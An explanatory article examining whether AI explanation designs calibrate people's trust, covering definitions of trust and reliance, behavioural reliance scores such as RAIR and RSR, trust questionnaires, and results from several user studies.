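# Can an explanation design be shown to calibrate people's trust in AI?

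## What it means to say that an explanation calibrates trust

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy that system is. The idea comes from research on autopilots, process controllers and other automation, and design guides for artificial intelligence (AI) products now treat it as a goal. One tool they recommend is an explanation design, which is a repeatable way of presenting reasons, evidence or limits alongside the AI's output. Designers, vendors and regulators often say that a good explanation design leads people to trust the system about as much as it deserves.

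*Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in a guidebook for product designers by Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), uses the example of a plant-identification app. A hiker photographs a shrub and asks whether it is poison oak. The app answers yes or no, and the hiker accepts the answer or overrules it. Suppose the app is right about 80 of every 100 shrubs and the hiker accepts all 100 answers. The hiker is then wrong about 20 shrubs, and each mistake leads to a rash or a needless detour. The designer adds an explanation, such as a coloured overlay on the parts of the leaf that most influenced the answer, and claims that hikers will now know when to believe the app. Testing that claim requires some definitions.

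### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition many later authors have adopted. Lee and See deliberately distinguished trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, and that attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

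*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of capability is distrust and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

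Calibrating trust takes more than getting its overall level right. Lee and See added resolution, which is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment and not just to the machine as a whole. In the plant app example, suppose the overlay makes the hiker warier, so that the hiker now accepts 80 answers in 100, exactly the app's success rate, but has no idea which 20 to overrule. On average the hiker then accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Overruling a yes-or-no answer means adopting the opposite one, so the hiker is also correct on the 4 wrong answers overruled, which makes 68 shrubs in total, compared with 80 under blind acceptance. The acceptance rate now matches the app's reliability, but the decisions are worse because the hiker lacks discrimination, the ability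 to tell the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong.

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right; the wary hiker makes each error 16 times. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, uses these definitions and calls reliance appropriate when users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. It also reports an objection from Fok and Weld (2023). A person who is 60% accurate at some task does well, when unsure, to accept the answer of an AI that is 99.999% accurate. If that answer turns out to be wrong, grading by outcome counts the acceptance as a failure, although the policy was sound. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, by whether the person accepted advice where the AI was likely to do better and rejected it where the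 AI was likely to do worse.

### Warranted trust

Trust can also match a system's quality by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Its example is an AI with a high-quality interface. A large budget tends to produce both a good interface and a good model, so a user who judges the AI by its interface will often trust a good model. But that trust is unwarranted even when the model is good, because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change.

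Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing the real quality of the model (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle), and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted. The test can be extended to an explanation design by running it with and without the explanation. If the design calibrates trust, trust should follow the change in quality more closely when people can see the explanation, rather than rising equally for good and bad models.

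Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether users have access to the patterns that distinguish correct cases from incorrect ones. For example, a model might be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than chance. If an explanation revealed that the model does well on one kind of input and badly on another, users could anticipate when to believe it, even though its accuracy has not changed. A successful explanation will therefore sometimes lower trust, and the paper lists greater distrust of an untrustworthy AI among the proper aims of explanation.

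Mehrotra and colleagues, however, count trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness, whatever caused the belief. Their example is a shopper who trusts an online store because its website looks polished. This definition is reasonable for describing one person at one moment, but it is too weak for judging a design, because the designer is promising that the explanation will keep working when the model changes or the cases get harder.

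### The main designs

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for building explanations for people without technical training, lists twelve forms of explanation, including highlighted features, similar examples and counterfactuals. Design guides also often include written rationales and statements of confidence or accuracy.

| Design | What the user gets | In the plant app |
|---|---|---|
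| Highlighted features | The parts of the input that weighed most in the answer | A coloured overlay on the leaf edges |
| Similar examples | Other cases that closely resemble this one | Photographs of the nearest-looking shrubs, with their names |
| Counterfactual | A small change to the input that would flip the answer | "With three leaflets instead of five, the answer would be yes" |
| Written rationale | Reasons in ordinary sentences, sometimes with sources | A short paragraph on leaf shape and stem, with a link to a field guide |
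| Stated confidence | The model's estimate that this particular answer is right | "Not poison oak (80%)" |
| Stated accuracy | How often the system is right overall | "Correct on 80 of 100 test photographs" |

Stated confidence and stated accuracy are disclosures, meaning they give facts about the system's reliability but no reasons for its answer. Stated accuracy is the same for every shrub, so it can correct a hiker's general opinion of the app but cannot by itself show which 20 answers are wrong. Stated confidence varies from shrub to shrub, so it could help identify the wrong answers if the model's confidence is lower on them.

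Designs that give reasons also have weaknesses, which Jin and colleagues described after a study with 32 lay participants. Highlighted features are easy to understand, but they encourage people to see causes where there are none and to confirm what they already thought. Similar examples let users reason by analogy but do not show them which features to compare. Counterfactuals help users tell two outcomes apart but can also confuse them.

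### Who makes the claim

Google PAIR writes in its guidebook that, based on the system's explanations, "the user should know when to trust the system's predictions" and when to use their own judgement. Its companion design pattern, *Set the right expectations*, makes a similar claim about disclosure. A warning that a prediction could be wrong may reduce trust in that prediction, but users may rely on the product more over the longer term because they are less likely to over-trust it and be disappointed. A single laboratory session could not confirm this forecast, because it concerns behaviour over months.

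*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) includes a strategy called "Calibrate trust using explanations". The strategy is for designers to be upfront about what the system does well and badly, which is disclosure; giving a rationale for a particular output is a separate strategy. To check the principles, 18 design practitioners spent about an hour each looking for examples in nine commercial applications, then rated the principles for clarity and relevance. Two product teams also tried the principles in their design work. Such exercises can show that designers understand the advice and can apply it, but these did not measure whether any user's trust came closer to what the product deserved.

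Microsoft's guidance is more guarded. *Make clear why the system did what it did* (2021) lists "appropriate reliance" among its goals, but tells designers to apply the guideline judiciously because the mere presence of an explanation raises trust and may cause over-reliance. The corresponding pattern for explaining a single decision, *Pattern 11A* (2021), says that users will understand the system's reasoning, predict its behaviour and troubleshoot it. It reports no measured effect on reliance, and one of its two reasons for using the pattern is that policy or regulation requires an explanation.

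Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* sets three goals for product teams: give users a realistic picture of the system, signal when they should check its output, and make checking easier. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived those goals from obstacles they observed in multiple studies. Such studies are good evidence of what goes wrong, but whether a given explanation fixes the problem is a separate question. Microsoft acknowledges this, noting that many remedies can backfire, that even incorrect explanations can increase trust, and that evidence from user research is "indispensable".

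### Five blanks

"Explanations calibrate trust" is a causal claim with most of its parts missing. Written out, it runs:

> Showing **[which design]** instead of **[what comparison]** brings the trust of **[which people]** doing **[which task]** closer to what the AI deserves, according to **[which measure]**.

The design has to be specific because "an explanation" covers every entry in the table above and many variants of each. Google PAIR points out that even a simple display of high, medium and low confidence depends on where the team sets the cut-offs.

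The useful baseline for testing an explanation is the same advice without the explanation. Comparing hikers who have the app and its explanation with hikers who have no app mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. Since the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust, a second comparison group that sees an uninformative explanation would help to separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation.

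Whether an explanation can calibrate someone's trust depends partly on what that person already knows. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but Jacovi and colleagues argue that a lay user with no notion of what good reasoning looks like in the domain cannot gain trust from inspecting it. Similarly, a botanist can see from the overlay that the app relied on the wrong part of the leaf, but a novice doesn't know which part matters.

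The task matters because some answers are easy to check once the right evidence is on the screen. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze, which Passi and colleagues repeat. If the AI answers only that a path exists, the user must solve the maze to verify it, but if the AI draws the path, the user can check it in a moment. Most advice can't be checked this easily. The AI's error rate also matters, as does whether people trusted it too much or too little to begin with. Where everyone over-trusts, any design that makes people warier will seem to calibrate trust, but the same design will make calibration worse where people already trust too little.

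Studies differ most in how they measure calibration. Among the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, one defines appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people used the model's right predictions and ignored its wrong ones. Another subtracts an ideal allocation from the participant's actual one, and a third checks whether perceived performance agrees with actual performance. Two studies that report the same success can therefore have measured different things.

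Passi and colleagues report that Goyal and others (2023) studied people judging the output of a question-answering system. People agreed with 47% of the incorrect answers when they had a background explanation, meaning outside information that helps people check an answer, and 61% when they did not. The explanation therefore reduced over-reliance, but a claim that it calibrated trust also needs evidence about whether people agreed less with correct answers, which these figures don't provide.

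### Why "users trusted it more" is not enough

Getting people to report more trust is much easier than any of this, and the guides sometimes treat it as enough. Google PAIR suggests that designers decide whether to show a model's confidence by asking people to rate how much they trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with the explanation. Neither question covers whether the recommendation was right. If hikers' scores go up after the designer adds the overlay, they may have recognized that the app is good, or they may have become more likely to believe its 20 mistakes.

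Relying on such scores can even lead to choosing the wrong design. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and others with 1,150 lay participants on an online drawing and guessing platform. People who saw similar examples felt they understood the AI better and rated it as more capable. Counterfactual examples did not always improve those perceptions, partly because they exposed the AI's limitations. A team that chose the design with the highest user ratings would have dropped the explanation that showed users more about where the AI fails.

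Reported trust is also weak evidence about people's decisions. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case where an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. They add that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They sorted the datasets in one benchmark for explanations of language models and found that only two or three involved both enough effort and high enough stakes for the question of trust to be meaningful.

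## Behavioural scores: counting right and wrong reliance

Because ratings of trust are weak evidence about decisions, many researchers count the decisions themselves. In the usual experiment, a person answers yes-or-no questions with known answers, and after each answer sees the AI's advice and may revise. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Most behavioural scores are a count of some of these outcomes divided by a count of others, and the choice of outcomes can decide whether an explanation design appears to work.

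### Eight outcomes, three sets of labels

In the table below, the three letters of each code stand for the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer, with R for right and W for wrong. For example, if a hiker thinks a shrub is harmless but accepts an app's correct warning that it is poison oak, the code is WRR.

| Code | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
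|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| WWR | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| WRW | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| WRR | Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
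| RWW | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| RWR | Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| RRW | Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| RRR | Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), describes the three views. The traditional view compares the AI's advice only with the person's final answer, so anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer counts as having over-relied, even if they held the same answer before seeing the advice.

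Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because the traditional view cannot distinguish a person who judged the advice to be good from one who already agreed with it. They leave out the four outcomes in which the person's first answer matches the advice. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person abandons the answer they shared with the AI, Schemmer and colleagues regard the result as collaboration, not reliance.

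Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) developed the dominance view in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to measure how far an AI pulls people's decisions in a good or bad direction. They name all eight outcomes. They use "over-reliance" to mean only that the person gave up their own answer for the AI's, so over-reliance can be beneficial.

The common scores follow from the table.

| Score | What it measures | Formula | Needs a first answer? |
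|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice | (WWW + WRR + RWW + RRR) / all cases | No |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice that people followed | (WWW + RWW) / (WWW + WWR + RWW + RWR) | No |
| Under-reliance | Right advice that people rejected | (WRW + RRW) / (WRW + WRR + RRW + RRR) | No |
| Switch rate | Disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer | (WRR + RWW) / (WRW + WRR + RWW + RWR) | Yes |
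| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice | WRR / (WRW + WRR) | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice | RWR / (RWW + RWR) | Yes |

Schemmer and colleagues also use the word "over-reliance", but for RWW alone, so their rate of over-reliance is 1 − RSR.

The dominance scores are odds ratios. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, an update of the framework from the same group, measure "automation bias" as

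[RWW / (N − RWW)] ÷ [RWR / (N − RWR)],

where N is the number of cases. A value above 1 means that people gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than they held on to them. A second ratio compares WRW with WRR in the same way and measures "self-anchoring bias", the tendency to keep a wrong first answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, argue that these ratios capture the same effects as RSR and RAIR, and chose the simpler pair for their own study. The automation-bias ratio passes 1 exactly where RSR passes 50%. (Campagner and colleagues write that it equals 1 when RSR is 0, which does not follow from their formula.) The size of the ratio is harder to compare across studies, since it also depends on N. With 10 cases of RWW and 20 of RWR, RSR is 67% however many other cases there are, but the ratio is 0.44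 if N is 100 and 0.49 if N is 1,000.

### Less over-reliance, worse decisions

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 70 of them. One group of people sees only the advice. A second group also sees an explanation in design B, and a third sees one in design C.

| | Advice only | Design B | Design C | Always follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 56 | 42 | 56 | 70 |
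| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 24 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Rejections that were correct | 6 of 20 | 12 of 40 | 12 of 26 | None made |
| Final score | 62 | 54 | 68 | 70 |

Design B makes decisions worse, although both designs cut over-reliance by 20 points and would look equally successful in a study that reported only over-reliance. It leads people to reject 6 more pieces of wrong advice but also 14 more pieces of right advice, so the score drops by 8. People with design B follow right and wrong advice equally often, so they show no discrimination between the two. Of the advice they reject, 30% is wrong, the same share as if they rejected advice at random, so a banner reading "Be careful" could produce the same figures.

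Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, proved the general result. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and people who cannot tell right advice from wrong follow a share *f* of it, their expected accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *f*.

With the AI's accuracy *a* at 70%, this gives an expected accuracy of 62% when people follow 80% of the advice and 54% when they follow 60%. For any AI that beats chance, expected accuracy rises with *f*, the share of advice followed, and equals the AI's own accuracy when people follow all of it. So people who can't tell good advice from bad cannot be expected to beat the AI, and making them warier lowers their expected accuracy further.

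Real interventions can behave like design B. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI in different roles. The "Devil's Advocate" role reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The "Analyzer" role reduced both errors when the AI performed badly, which is better evidence that it helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Design C does improve discrimination, because people follow 80% of right advice but only 60% of wrong advice. Yet they would have scored higher by accepting all the advice. Each correct rejection adds a point to the AI's 70 and each mistaken one takes a point away, so design C ends at 70 + 12 − 14 = 68. People beat the AI only if more than half of their rejections are correct. Complementary performance also requires them to beat their own score without the AI. Design C therefore supports the claim that an explanation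 helps people tell good advice from bad, but not the claim that people and AI together outperform the AI.

Final scores can be misleading too. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with an AI that is right 70% of the time. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right, so their discrimination is excellent but they are far too reluctant to follow the AI. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, and every rejection is a mistake.

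### Separating discrimination from willingness to follow

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying how people tell signal from noise, splits these two quantities. Let H be the share of right advice that people follow and F the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

*d′* = z(H) − z(F) and *c* = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. Discrimination is *d′*, and *c* is the general tendency to reject advice, negative for people who tend to accept it. In the example, *d′* is 0 for advice alone, 0 for design B and 0.59 for design C. Design B moves only *c*, from −0.84 to −0.25. (*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related split between losses from relying too much or too little and losses from failing to tell cases apart.)

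Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this method to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They looked at cases where the person and the AI disagreed, so their H is the same as RAIR and their F is 1 − RSR. People adopted right opposing advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong opposing advice 80% of the time. Because they also rejected 66% of the right advice, these averages give a *d′* of only about 0.43. Four of the datasets also included groups that received explanations. Across the 16 such groups, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination.

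RSR can be misread as easily as over-reliance can, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. Their 199 participants (after one exclusion) judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw a text classifier's advice, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

| | RAIR | RSR | Change in accuracy, first to final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | −1.6 points |
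| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | +2.5 points |

People in the advice-only group mostly kept their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. They kept 72% of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong (an RSR of 72%) and 70% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right (an RAIR of 30%). Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR to mean that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but it could also reflect this general tendency to keep the first answer.

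It is better to compare how often people follow opposing advice when it is right and when it is wrong. The difference, which equals RAIR + RSR − 1, was 1.5 points without the highlights and 8.3 points with them. The increase of nearly 7 points is uncertain because its standard error is about 6 points if the four rates are independent, and somewhat less if people who switch readily do so for both good and bad advice.

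The change in accuracy is firmer evidence, because it differed significantly between the groups. Schemmer and colleagues had picked the reviews so that the advice was right on exactly half of them, less often than the participants were on their own. Switching to the advice more often but indiscriminately would therefore have lowered accuracy slightly. The highlights seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad on this task, which makes the experiment a modest real counterpart to design C. But final accuracy with the highlights was only 56%, not significantly higher than before people saw the advice, so the experiment found no complementary performance.

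### When agreement looks like reliance

The 100-case table doesn't include people's first answers, so very different groups could have produced its figures. The two groups below both match the advice-only column.

| | Group that ignores the advice | Group that often switches |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that are right | 62 | 50 |
| First answers that differ from the advice | 20 | 50 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 0 | 30 |
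| RAIR | 0% | 60% |
| RSR | 100% | 40% |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance, traditional view | 80% | 80% |
| Final score | 62 | 62 |

The first group never changed an answer, so its 24 cases of "over-reliance" are all mistakes people had made before the AI gave advice. The second group changed 9 answers from right to wrong after bad advice and 21 from wrong to right after good advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the traditional definition an approximation because it mixes explicit reliance with cases where people's own judgement happened to match the AI's output.

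Agreement with an AI can also make people seem to discriminate between right and wrong advice when they aren't using the advice at all. Suppose an expert never reads the AI's advice and answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, whether or not the AI is right. The expert's answers will match 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, which is outstanding discrimination on the traditional scores.

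Berger and colleagues' averages suggest how large the problem is in practice. The AI was wrong in about 23% of cases. In about 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong but the person's first answer was right, and the remaining 10% or so were shared mistakes. If people keep an answer once the AI confirms it, as Berger and colleagues assume, these shared mistakes make up roughly four-fifths of what the traditional view would call over-reliance. The AI did not cause those mistakes, though it may have made people surer of them.

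Campagner and colleagues found a similar pattern among doctors. In one of their four medical datasets, 12 radiologists judged knee scans with advice from a simulated AI. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80%. Two judges with those accuracies and independent errors would agree on 67% of yes-or-no scans without communicating. The radiologists ended up agreeing with the AI in 71% of cases and switched to its answer in only 3%.

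These problems do not invalidate a randomised comparison. If people are randomly assigned to see the explanation or not, and both groups answer the same questions, their first answers should be about equally good and shared mistakes should inflate over-reliance equally in both groups. A difference between the groups is then still an effect of the explanation, but the traditional scores cannot show what kind of effect it is. Highlighted words, for example, might help people judge the AI's advice or just help them answer the question themselves. Comparing levels of over-reliance between studies is riskier, because a harder task or less skilled participants can change the level even when people treat advice the same way.

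### What the two-step scores leave out

RAIR and RSR solve the problem of agreement by excluding every case where the person's initial answer matches the AI's. That removes about two-thirds of the cases in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Some of these cases matter for explanations. Suppose the hiker wrongly thinks a shrub is harmless and the app labels it harmless too, but the overlay shows that the app analysed a neighbouring plant. The hiker looks again and gets it right. This WWR case is a good outcome for the design, perhaps the best available, but neither RAIR nor RSR counts it.

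Campagner and colleagues try to recover such cases by asking how confident people are before and after the advice. Their appropriate-reliance score is

(WRR + RWR + WWR + RRR↑ + WWW↓) / N,

where the arrows mean that confidence rose or fell. A person who stays wrong but becomes less sure therefore counts as a partial success of the advice. The idea is sensible, but the scoring has a ceiling: a doctor who is already fully confident in a right answer cannot become more so, and the case then counts as a failure. After a correction for chance, the scores for the four medical datasets ran from −0.59 to 0.04, where 0 is what chance would produce. The ceiling may account for some of that poor showing.

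Dropping the agreements also leaves few cases to count. Casolin and colleagues gave each participant 12 bird photographs to identify, with wrong advice on 5. RSR counts only those of the 5 that the participant had first identified correctly. People were right roughly 60% of the time on their own, which leaves about three photographs per person, so a single decision can move someone's RSR by 33 points.

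Researchers must also decide whether to pool all cases or average each person's score. Schemmer and colleagues' formula pools cases from all participants, so people who start with more wrong answers have more weight in RAIR. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two people, one who always rejects right advice after a wrong first answer and one who always accepts it. If each starts with one wrong answer, the pooled RAIR is 1/2. If the second person starts with two, it rises to 2/3, although neither person treats advice any differently. Averaging each person's own RAIR gives 1/2 both times. However, a participant who never disagrees with the AI has an RAIR of 0/0, which can't be averaged. Casolin and colleagues enter 50% for such people, a value set by convention rather than measured.

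When a question has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can both be wrong and still disagree, so WWW does not distinguish people who kept their own wrong answer from people who switched to the AI's. The two-step scores also require a first answer, which many working systems never collect. Schoeffer and colleagues built their analysis for advice that arrives together with the task, partly for that reason and partly because people may anchor on their first answer.

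### One dataset, several winners

Casolin and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the choice of score. They randomly assigned 274 people to see an AI's bird identifications alone or with one of three explanations: highlighted features, similar examples, or both.

| | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% | 7.2 points |
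| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% | 4.1 points |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% | 7.3 points |
| Combined | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% | 5.5 points |

A researcher who reported only RAIR would recommend the combined explanation. But that explanation scores lowest on RSR and final accuracy, and showing no explanation scores highest on both. Similar examples produce the largest gain from first to final answer, by a tenth of a point. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanations improved any form of reliance over advice alone, and they associated the two designs that include examples with more reliance on wrong advice. The high RAIR for those designs seems to reflect a greater willingness to switch answers. Participants followed right opposing advice more often than wrong opposing advice, by 30 points without an explanation and by 23 points with the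 combined one.

Campagner and colleagues' medical datasets change places in the same way. Doctors judging endoscopy videos had the highest final agreement with the AI, at 81%, while orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays were at 72%. But the X-ray readers switched to the AI's answer in 19% of cases and the endoscopy group in 7%. A ranking by agreement puts endoscopy first, and a ranking by how much the AI changed people's minds puts X-rays first. (The X-ray figures come from only seven doctors and 12 images.)

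Scores with the same name can have different definitions. Campagner and colleagues describe the switch rate in one place as a share of all tasks and in another as a share of initial disagreements. For the group that often switches in the earlier example, those definitions give 30% and 60%. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean following a larger share of the AI's advice than is correct, regardless of which pieces of advice people follow. By that definition, design B turns over-reliance into under-reliance, because people now follow 60% of the advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time. People using design C still over-rely, following 74%. If a study published the eight outcome counts for each group, readers could calculate all of these scores and see which conclusions hold under different definitions.

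## Questionnaires and stated preferences

Behavioural scores measure reliance, but Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and researchers usually measure attitudes by asking people about them. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. A designer who offers a questionnaire score as evidence needs to know whether the questionnaire measures trust and whether a higher score would mean better calibration.

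### How researchers build and check a questionnaire

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a trust questionnaire with only two questions: whether you trust the machine's outputs and whether you would follow its advice. The second question is about intended behaviour, so a score that adds the two answers mixes trust with reliance.

Longer questionnaires cover many aspects of trust, and researchers average the answers. They most often use the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA), which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. In its AI version, people rate 12 statements, such as "The AI is dependable" and "The AI is deceptive", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

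Questionnaire developers usually begin by asking a group of people to respond to a large pool of statements. They then use exploratory factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could explain the correlations among the answers. They drop statements that do not clearly belong to one factor. A new group responds to the remaining statements, and a confirmatory factor analysis tests whether the proposed factors fit the new answers. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), for example, used 455 people for the exploratory step and 479 for the confirmatory one, and compared a three-factor model with a model in which every statement measures the same thing.

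Developers also check reliability, which is how consistently people answer the different statements. The common measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the statements / variance of the total score),

where *k* is the number of statements. Alpha approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest. It doesn't show that the statements are about trust, since a dozen paraphrases of "I like this app" would also get a high alpha. A separate check, convergent validity, looks at whether the score correlates with other measures of similar attitudes. Finally, scores should go up and down with the quality of the system that people are judging.

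Recent scales pass many of these checks but differ in how many factors they divide trust into. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) found two, cognitive and affective trust, which correlated at 0.78. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found four: competence, combined benevolence and integrity, affective trust, and perceived risk. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested a model that separated benevolence from integrity, but the two correlated at 0.966, so the study merged them. These differences matter for explanations because a warmer tone in a written rationale could raise affective trust, and with it the total score, without giving users any information about the system's competence.

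Scores on the four-factor scale correlated with how often people said they used generative AI (0.44), which suggests that the scale measures something related to behaviour. The scores also correlated with self-reported addiction tendencies (0.38), so a high score is not evidence that someone has judged the AI well.

### Testing the most-used scale

Scharowski and colleagues recruited 1,485 US residents online and showed each a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants completed the TPA and a newer eight-statement questionnaire, the Trust Scale for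 the AI Context (TAI).

A single-factor model fitted the TAI reasonably well but not the TPA. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. In the new data, the one-factor model of the TPA scored 0.887 on a standard fit index, below the usual threshold of 0.95. Scharowski and colleagues then separated trust from distrust and removed two weak statements ("I am wary of the AI" and "I am familiar with the AI"), which raised the score to 0.961, though another index still missed its usual threshold. Both scales had good reliability, with an alpha of 0.95 for the TAI, 0.96 for the remaining trust statements in the TPA and 0.86 for the distrust statements.

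Both parts of the TPA also responded to the quality of the system. An earlier version of the paper, which kept all 12 statements, gives these averages on the scale from 1 to 7:

| | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |

These are large effects, but the differences in quality were enormous, so the experiment does not show that the TPA could distinguish an app that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. Participants also only watched the systems and never had to rely on them.

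It is harder to settle whether trust and distrust are separate. If they are, a newcomer to chatbots might have little of either, while an experienced user might have plenty of both. The experienced user might trust a chatbot to write poems but always check its references. Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 statements, which would give these two people similar scores near the middle of the scale, even though the experienced user's trust is much better calibrated.

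However, all the distrust statements in the TPA are negatively worded. People sometimes misread or skim negative statements, and this alone can produce a second factor, as it has in usability questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and do not consider their result conclusive. A questionnaire with positively and negatively worded statements about both trust and distrust would better test whether the two are separate. In the meantime, researchers can report the two scores separately without losing any information.

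### Do ratings predict decisions?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two explanation designs for a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food contained more than a given percentage of fat. One design showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right on 75% of the plates.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the decisions people would make with a real tool. In another experiment, people made their own judgments about plates of food with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both designs. People reported their trust by rating a single statement, "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", from 1 to 5.

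| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, proxy task | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust, real decisions | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the similar plates more in the proxy task, where they predicted the AI's answers, but trusted the list of ingredients more when making decisions. Yet they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the list of ingredients. Each person saw only about three mistakes with each design, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

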